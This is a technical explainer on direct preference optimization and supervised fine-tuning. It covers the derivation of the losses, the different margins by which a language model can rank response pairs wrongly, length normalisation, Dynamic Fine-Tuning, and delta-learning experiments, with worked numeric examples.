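# How preference-learning losses behave when a language model ranks responses wrongly

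## The losses, and what it means to rank a pair wrongly

Preference learning methods fine-tune a language model on comparisons between responses. Each prompt comes with two responses and a label marking which is better, and training adjusts the model's probabilities to fit the labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method for doing this with a fixed dataset. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate model of what people prefer and then trains the language model to score well under that model.

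Developers still use DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The pipeline in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) runs DPO after reinforcement learning, and the one in *Limite 1B* (2026) includes a short DPO run before its first reinforcement-learning run.

A model trained this way often gives the worse response of a pair the higher probability, contrary to what one might expect. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the well-known preference-tuned models they tested gave the better response the higher probability on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. Whether that is a failure depends on what it means to get a pair wrong, and the formulas of the losses allow several meanings.

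### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

These are positive and sum to one, so no token can gain probability unless others lose some. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

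$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A log-probability is never above zero. A value of −60, or a probability of about $10^{-26}$, is normal for a response of a few sentences because any exact string of that length is very unlikely. A log-probability is therefore informative only when compared with that of another string.

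A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the simplest loss of this kind. Given a response to imitate, the loss is its negative log-probability. On a preference dataset the response to imitate is normally the chosen one, $y_c$:

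$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

The SFT loss does not include the rejected response $y_r$. Preference training usually starts from the model that SFT produces. Chen and colleagues note that some developers run SFT on the chosen responses from the same preference dataset, while others use unrelated instruction data.

### Labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The label can come from a human rater, another language model acting as judge, or a rule of thumb. For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3*, for example, the developers took the chosen response from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected one from a much smaller model (Qwen 3 0.6B), without asking a judge to compare the two.

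To learn from labels one needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden numerical reward $r(x, y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, either is equally likely to be labeled as preferred. The better response is preferred 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3. DPO depends on the fact that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

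This assumption is stronger than it looks. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the log-odds of preferences (the logarithm of the probability of winning over that of losing) have to add up along any chain of responses. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. Circular preferences break this rule, and so does a consistent ordering in which A also beats C only 73% of the time. A bigger network doesn't help, because the problem is in the form of the preference model, which DPO also assumes.

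### DPO in four steps

RLHF and DPO share an objective. The policy should earn a high reward while staying close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint that training starts from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is useful because a reward model is only trustworthy near the limited set of responses it was fitted to, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

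RLHF fits $r$ first and then maximises this expression by trial and error. DPO derives the same optimum algebraically. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert divides the derivation into four steps.

1. Solve the objective for the best policy. For a given prompt the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where
$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$
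and $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible responses that makes $q$ add up to one. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term is smallest when $\pi = q$. So the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is $q$: the reference model, with each response reweighted by its reward.

2. Turn this round to get the reward from the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives
$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

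3. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it runs over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and only the difference in rewards matters. It cancels.

4. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels.

The result, for one pair, is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

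Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be written in the form used in step 2, up to a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so the substitution loses no generality.

### Three margins

The loss is easier to read after regrouping its four log-probabilities, with the policy's two together and the reference model's two together. (Lambert's code for the loss, all four lines of it, does exactly this.) That gives three quantities:

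$$\begin{aligned} m &= \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x) && \text{policy margin}\\ m_{\text{ref}} &= \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x) && \text{reference margin}\\ d &= m - m_{\text{ref}} && \text{relative margin} \end{aligned}$$

and the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\beta d)$. Nothing else about the pair enters it. The reference margin is a fixed number for each pair, which a developer can compute once before training. The relative margin measures how far the policy has moved from there in the direction of the label.

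At the start of training, the policy is normally a copy of the reference model, so $d = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on every pair, whether the model ranks it rightly or wrongly and by whatever margin. The ranking can affect the size of DPO's first update on a pair only through the gradients of the log-probabilities.

Step 2 of the derivation also gives the optimal value of $d$, which is the difference in reward divided by β. For a given difference in reward, a larger β therefore allows a smaller departure from the reference margin.

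### Four ways for a pair to be wrong

People use "wrong" for at least four conditions, often without saying which:

- The policy margin is negative. The policy gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one, and the pair is wrongly ranked.
- The relative margin is negative. Compared with the reference model, the policy has shifted towards the rejected response.
- The reference margin is negative. The model had the pair the wrong way round before preference training began.
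- The label is wrong. The response marked as chosen is really the worse one, and the pair is mislabelled.

The table below uses invented log-probabilities, with β = 0.1, to show how these come apart.

| Pair | Reference model: chosen, rejected | Reference margin | Policy: chosen, rejected | Policy margin | Relative margin | DPO loss | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −60, −50 | −10 | −58, −52 | −6 | +4 | 0.51 | right |
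| B | −40, −48 | +8 | −43, −46 | +3 | −5 | 0.97 | right |
| C | −55, −52 | −3 | −50, −54 | +4 | +7 | 0.40 | right |
| D | −45, −47 | +2 | −41, −52 | +11 | +9 | 0.34 | wrong |

Pair A causes most of the confusion. Training has moved it in the right direction and its loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.51, yet the policy still gives the rejected response $e^6$, or about 400, times the probability of the chosen one. The policy ranks pair B correctly, but this pair has the highest loss in the table because the reference model ranked it correctly by a larger margin. In pair C, DPO has corrected a wrong ranking, which is what people usually picture preference training doing. Pair D has the lowest loss, even though the policy has moved towards the worse response.

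The policy margin is the sum of the reference margin and the relative margin, so it is positive whenever both of them are. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this as a sanity check. They show that if the reference margin is not negative and the DPO loss on the pair is 0.6 or less, the policy ranks the pair correctly. The relative margin is positive in this case because the loss is below 0.693. Chen and colleagues add that the condition is unlikely to hold for every pair in practice, since real reference models rank many pairs wrongly.

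Over a dataset, ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive policy margin, and reward accuracy is the share with a positive relative margin. Both are 75% in the table, although A and B, half of the pairs, each count as correct under only one of the two measures. A dataset containing only pairs like A would have a reward accuracy of 100% and a ranking accuracy of zero. So the reward accuracy in a DPO training log gives little idea of how the policy ranks responses.

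It is debatable whether ranking accuracy or reward accuracy matters more. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more practical, because users get responses sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to a reference model, though they don't recommend it as a measure of a model's quality. DPO's loss, however, drives up reward accuracy. Wills and colleagues study the population version of reward accuracy, which they call "contextual preference accuracy". They show that if the predictor can be any function of a prompt and two responses, every minimiser of the expected logistic loss also maximises this accuracy. If a predictor doesn't reach the minimum loss, its accuracy falls short of the maximum by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. This guarantee is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 still permits a shortfall of 20 percentage points. It also concerns only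 the relative margin, and they state that a positive relative margin doesn't imply a positive policy margin.

No margin shows whether a pair's label is right. If a pair is mislabelled and its policy margin is negative, the policy already ranks the better response higher, and training on the pair pushes it towards the wrong ranking. Even careful raters can be expected to produce some wrong labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 1, a single rater picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time. Chen and colleagues define the chosen response as the one that most raters prefer, but they note that most datasets either have one rater per pair or publish only the aggregated preference. You therefore usually can't tell a clear preference from a near tie using the published data.

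### Length

Every token adds a term to the log-probability that is zero or negative, so extending a response never raises its total. Longer responses therefore strongly tend to have lower totals. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 100-token response totals −50 and a 200-token response totals −100. A long, predictable response can still have a higher total than a short, surprising one.

This matters because chosen responses tend to be longer. Judges often rate responses with more information as more helpful, and larger models write more. In the preference data for the Instruct models in *Olmo 3*, before any filtering, the 80th percentile of the difference in length (chosen minus rejected) was 538 tokens for pairs judged by a GPT model and 564 for pairs from a large and a small model. The developers then capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn subsets to keep the tuned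 model from becoming verbose.

A common way to correct for length when measuring rankings is to divide each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.4, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.6. The totals are −120 and −60, so the pair is wrongly ranked by total log-probability but correctly ranked by average. In Chen and colleagues' measurements on one dataset, dividing by length raised the ranking accuracy of four preference-tuned models from 40–42% to 53–54%.

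Neither the total likelihood nor the length-normalised version is clearly the right one to use. The total is the probability that the policy produces that exact string, whereas Chen and colleagues object that it is unclear how one would sample from the length-normalised likelihood. But a long answer has many near-paraphrases that share the probability between them, so a very low total for one of them doesn't show that the policy seldom gives answers of that sort. A negative policy margin is much better evidence of a real misranking when the two responses are of similar length.

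Length normalisation can also go into the loss. The reference model already removes part of the problem, since length lowers both models' log-probabilities alike and the relative margin starts at zero whatever the lengths. But small changes per token still accumulate over a long response. The length-normalised DPO loss, which *Olmo 3* uses, divides each response's log-ratio by its length:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

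When the loss averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it, β is on a different scale. The Olmo 3 developers set it to 5, which for a 500-token response multiplies the summed log-ratio by 0.01. Both forms are in use, sometimes within one paper. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes experiments with sums in the standard setting and with per-token averages in the Olmo setting.

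The two forms can rank the same pair in opposite orders under the same policy. If a 300-token chosen response has gained 6 in log-probability since the start of training and a 100-token rejected response has gained 4, the relative margin is +2 when summed over tokens and −0.02 when averaged per token. Reward accuracies from two training runs are therefore comparable only if both runs treat length the same way.

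## Supervised fine-tuning on responses of mixed quality

Since the reference model is usually an SFT checkpoint, the reference margins are largely the work of SFT. That many of them are negative is less surprising than it sounds, because nothing in the SFT loss compares one response with another. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is 1 for every example. It is 1 if the policy already gives the chosen response nearly all its probability, if the policy strongly favours the rejected response, and if the label is wrong. (The step can still vary in size, since $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ itself differs between responses.) SFT can lower the rejected response's probability only as a side effect.

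### The optimum copies the data

Suppose a dataset holds several responses to one prompt, and $f(y)$ is the share of them that are $y$. The average SFT loss on that prompt is

$$-\sum_y f(y) \log \pi(y \mid x) = H(f) + \mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(f)$ depends only on the data, and the KL term is zero only when $\pi = f$. So a model with unlimited capacity that reaches the minimum reproduces the frequencies in the data. If one poor answer occurs three times and a good answer once, the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the policy margin of the good answer over the poor one is $\log(0.25/0.75) \approx -1.1$. More training doesn't help, because this policy is already optimal for the loss. If the three poor answers are worded differently, each gets 0.25 and none of them outranks the good one, but a sampled answer is still poor three times out of four.

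SFT favours common answers from the first update. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a single SFT step in a simplified attention model where each question has many answers. The most frequent answer gets the largest update, and rarer ones get smaller positive updates.

SFT on only the chosen responses of a preference dataset should avoid this problem. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the SFT loss goes to zero, the chosen response's probability goes to 1 and the rejected one's to 0, which ranks them correctly. But chosen responses in real datasets are not uniformly good. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored four general open preference datasets with an independent reward model, and the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The reward model also makes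 mistakes, so some of the remaining pairs may be labeled correctly, but the result suggests that SFT on chosen responses trains the model to imitate a fair number of mediocre ones.

In practice, SFT also stops while the loss is still far above zero, often after a single pass through the data. The resulting ranking therefore depends a lot on the initial model and on how far each training step moves it.

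### One step on three responses

A small example shows how slowly SFT corrects a wrong ranking. Whole responses are the options of one softmax, and the policy gives probability 0.1 to the chosen response, 0.4 to the rejected one and 0.5 to all others together. The policy margin is therefore $\log(0.1/0.4) \approx -1.39$.

The derivative of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. With respect to each of the other two scores, it is minus that response's probability, which gives −0.4 and −0.5. One SFT step of size 0.1 on the scores therefore changes them by +0.09, −0.04 and −0.05. To first order, each response's log-probability changes by its score change minus the probability-weighted average of the three score changes, which is −0.032.

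| Response | Probability before | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.122 |
| Rejected | 0.4 | −0.04 | −0.008 |
| All others | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.018 |

The margin improves by 0.13, to about −1.26, and the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. It takes twelve such steps on this one example before the chosen response overtakes the rejected one. Almost all of the improvement comes from the chosen response becoming more probable. The rejected response loses less than 1% of its probability. The calculation does not use the label "rejected", and the other responses lose a larger proportion of their probability than the rejected one because they started with more.

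### Similar responses rise together

In this example each response has a score of its own. In a real network all responses share the same parameters, and a step that raises one response also moves others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this effect into factors. After one small step of size η on a training response $u$, the log-probabilities of the tokens in some other response $o$ change by approximately

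$$\Delta \log \pi(o) \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(o)\, \mathcal{K}(o,u)\, \mathcal{G}(u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the policy's prediction minus the training target, and gives the direction of the push. $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, as the subtraction did above. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, compares how the scores of the two responses depend on the parameters, and so measures how similarly the model treats them. Their introductory example is a classifier of handwritten digits, where a training step on an image of a 4 also makes the model more likely to classify a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

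Suppose, in the three-response example, that any push on the chosen response's score also moves the rejected response's score by a fraction $s$ of that push, and vice versa, while the remaining responses share nothing with either. One SFT step then changes the rejected response's log-probability by $0.058s - 0.008$, which is positive once $s$ exceeds about 0.14. With $s = 0.8$, the chosen response gains 0.064 and the rejected one gains 0.038, while the remaining responses lose probability. The margin grows by $0.13(1-s)$, or 0.026, which is a fifth of its growth without sharing. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, usually in the same language and format, so considerable similarity seems likely.

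*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports this pattern in OPT-350M, a small pretrained language model, fine-tuned on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues with an assistant. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together throughout training, and the rejected responses sometimes had the higher log-probability. Hong et al. attribute this to the SFT loss having no penalty on rejected responses, and their method adds one. Much of the rise probably reflects the model learning what a dialogue looks like, since chosen and rejected responses share that form.

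Yin and colleagues report the opposite for code. They fine-tuned three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 2,500 examples each for code correctness and code efficiency, and measured several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts every 100 updates. SFT raised the probability of the chosen responses, and they describe the other responses as becoming less likely because probabilities have to sum to one. That explanation isn't sufficient, because the sum only forces the other responses to fall in total, and the few responses being tracked are a tiny part of that total. In the example with $s = 0.8$, the rejected response rises even though the probabilities sum to one. The measurements may well differ between the two experiments because coding models have less left to learn about the general form of an answer. Whether SFT raises or lowers the probability of a rejected response seems to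 depend on the model and the data. SFT does not directly optimize the difference between the two responses in either case.

### Unlikely tokens and Dynamic Fine-Tuning

A different criticism of SFT concerns which parts of a response it learns most from. In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient averages $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, so a response counts in proportion to its reward and to how often the policy produces it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient in the same form:

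$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y_c]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y_c]$ acts as a reward of 1 for reproducing the training response exactly and 0 for anything else. Dividing by $\pi(y \mid x)$ cancels the probability of sampling that response, so the expression equals the gradient at the start of this section. The constant weight of 1 in that gradient is therefore equivalent to an inverse-probability weight in a policy gradient. Without the division, a response with probability one in a million would have a weight of one in a million.

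Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to the inverse-probability weight, and describe the gradients on unlikely responses as excessively large. This is true relative to a policy gradient, but in absolute terms the push on a target token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and can't exceed 1. A token with probability 0.01 still gets about ten times the push of one with probability 0.9. If a training response is mostly sensible but contains one surprising step, SFT therefore learns most from that step, whether it is right or wrong.

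Their proposed remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the multiplier constant in the gradient computation. Gradient descent then raises the target token's score in proportion to $p(1-p)$.

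| Probability of the target token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Under DFT, a model learns most from tokens it gives a moderate probability, and almost nothing from tokens it gives a very low one. DFT has to weight each token by that token's own probability. When Wu and colleagues used the probability of the whole response instead, the weights were so small that the model barely changed.

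DFT's gains on mathematical reasoning are large. Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, SFT lowered its score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. The gain was much smaller for the general-purpose LLaMA-3.2-3B, which averaged 1.2% before training, 3.2% after SFT and 4.7% after DFT. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. When a model hasn't learned a fact, it gives the right answer a low probability, and DFT then tends to give that answer little weight in training.

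These results support the idea that SFT puts too much weight on unlikely tokens, but give less support to the idea that those tokens are bad. After DFT training, the tokens with the lowest probability were generally connectives and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas, rather than reasoning mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may not need to fit such tokens closely.

DFT seems poorly suited to wrongly ranked pairs. An unlikely chosen response tends to contain tokens to which the policy assigns low probability, and DFT reduces the weight of these tokens. In the three-response example, if each response is one token, the DFT step is a tenth of the SFT step and raises the chosen response's probability by only 0.012. DFT relies on the model's existing probabilities, which helps when the training data are worse than the model but hurts when the model needs correcting.

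### SFT and DPO on the same weak data

Training the same model on the same pairs with SFT and with DPO shows directly what SFT leaves out. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using responses worse than the model's own. They took UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then tuned two Llama models with SFT on the remaining chosen responses and, separately, with DPO on the pairs, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

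| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT moved the models towards the weak responses, as we would expect from a loss that is lowest when a model copies the response frequencies in its training data. Training with DPO on the same text improved the models slightly. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that a difference in quality within a pair (the "delta") can improve a model even when neither response is as good as what the model already writes.

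They tested the idea by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs where both responses had three headings left it at 6.1. DPO therefore followed the direction of the difference within each pair, and when it preferred three headings, it went far past the number in its training responses. The experiment treated more headings as the goal, but a response with 81 headings is poor, so the result shows a risk of DPO as much as an advantage.

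A more realistic test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had completed its SFT stage. Its developers had built preference data from the responses of strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs that needed no judge, always treating the response from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. The average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before this training. Preferring responses from the 1.5B model, which scored 45.8, to those from a 0.5B model still raised the average to 59.3. SFT on Qwen responses helped only when they came from models stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may slightly understate the benefit of SFT, because the model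 had already had SFT on strong data. *Olmo 3* reports the same contrast with more capable models. SFT on Qwen 3 32B responses lowered the score on every evaluation, while DPO that preferred them to Qwen 3 0.6B responses brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector of parameters, and its strength is the cosine of its angle with the correct vector. Training on pairs moves the student along the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker teacher's. This difference points partly towards the correct vector even if both teachers are poor. The useful part of the signal is

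$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the strengths of the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, it is 0.072, so a student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than it is. The student improves if this exceeds a noise term for the teachers' errors that line up with its own. In high dimensions such errors rarely line up, and the proof also requires training to stop before the student fits the teachers' errors. The theorem is about a linear classifier and a loss without DPO's sigmoid, so it makes the result plausible for language models without establishing it.

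A difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses does not always help. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 72B over those from the 32B or 14B model made it worse. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found a more general problem with data from a single pair of models. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, and on regenerated versions in which one larger model wrote every chosen response and one smaller model wrote every rejected one. The original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

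Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses a stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$. With bullet points in 80% and 30% of responses, for example, the accuracy is 75%, and a larger dataset doesn't reduce it. DPO can then lower its loss by learning to use bullet points. Using more varied models to write the responses partly fixed this for most of the models they tested, even without a judge. It is unclear why Geng and colleagues did so well with single pairs. The size of the trained model can't be the whole reason, since Curci and colleagues saw a similar gap for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

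### When DPO amounts to SFT

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, which seems to contradict delta learning. They too started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and used a reward model to sort the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the tuned model's answers against a reference model's, with a correction for length. When the rejected response was always the worst one, better chosen responses raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the rejected response while always choosing the best one only moved the score between 33.6 and 36.5. Widening the gap in quality while keeping the chosen responses identical gained 0.8 to 1.4 points.

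Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the quality gaps between paired responses. Geng and colleagues found that a larger gap helps only up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and Pan and colleagues' pairs may mostly lie beyond that threshold. Even Pan and colleagues' weakest UltraFeedback pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8. The disagreement about the chosen responses is harder to explain, since Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit once these were as good as the model's own. The two studies used different measures, though. Pan and colleagues used a judge of conversational answers, while Geng and colleagues averaged scores over eleven mostly factual, mathematical and coding benchmarks.

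Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $f_c$ and $f_r$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{f_c(y \mid x)}{f_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The SFT optimum is $f_c$. If a response makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, SFT gives it probability 0.3. DPO multiplies its reference probability by $3^{1/\beta}$, which is about 59,000 for β = 0.1, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. A response that is equally common among chosen and rejected responses gets a multiplier of 1. At the usual small values of β, DPO therefore strongly favours responses that are over-represented among the chosen ones, even if they are rare there. The formula thus doesn't impose the limit suggested by Pan and colleagues,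 who conclude that one can't reasonably expect a policy to be much better than its chosen responses.

The two optima do coincide when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because $f_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then cancel. Pan and colleagues prove a related result for training itself. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are on-policy, meaning that the current policy generates them afresh as training proceeds. DPO's gradient contains $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)$, and the average of this over the policy's own responses is zero:

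$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

As long as DPO's weight on each pair stays near one half, the push away from the rejected responses therefore cancels out on average. For small β, what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

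This form of DPO is SFT on the chosen responses with a weak pull towards the reference model. To check this, Pan and colleagues compared it with further SFT on the same chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8, while their scores on the other four benchmarks differed by less than a point. On a smaller dataset, their scores differed by 0.6 points or less on all five benchmarks. DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the match is close but perhaps not exact.

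The cancellation depends on the rejected responses being typical of the current policy. When they come from a fixed weaker model, as in delta learning, their gradients don't average to zero, and DPO keeps pushing the policy away from whatever distinguishes them.

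## The DPO update on one wrongly ranked pair

SFT gives every training response a weight of 1. DPO gives each pair its own weight, which changes during training. This weight depends on the relative margin, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly don't necessarily get the largest weights. This is why DPO can be slow to correct a wrong ranking.

### Direction and weight

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is the relative margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. Since the reference margin is a constant, $d$ has the same gradient as the policy margin $m$, and the chain rule gives

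$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma(-\beta d)}_{\text{update weight}}\, \underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}$$

The update direction raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The update weight, which lies between 0 and 1, scales this pair's update. The factor β in front is the same for all pairs.

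In their analysis of the gradient, Rafailov and colleagues label the weight "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". The reward here is the implicit one, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the difference in implicit reward between the two responses is $\beta d$. The label is therefore accurate, but readers can easily take it to mean that the weight is high when the policy assigns the rejected response a higher probability. Pairs A and B from the earlier table of invented log-probabilities show that the two conditions differ. With β = 0.1, pair A, which the policy ranks wrongly (policy margin −6, relative margin +4), has a weight of 0.40, while pair B, which it ranks correctly (policy margin +3, relative margin −5), has a weight of 0.62.

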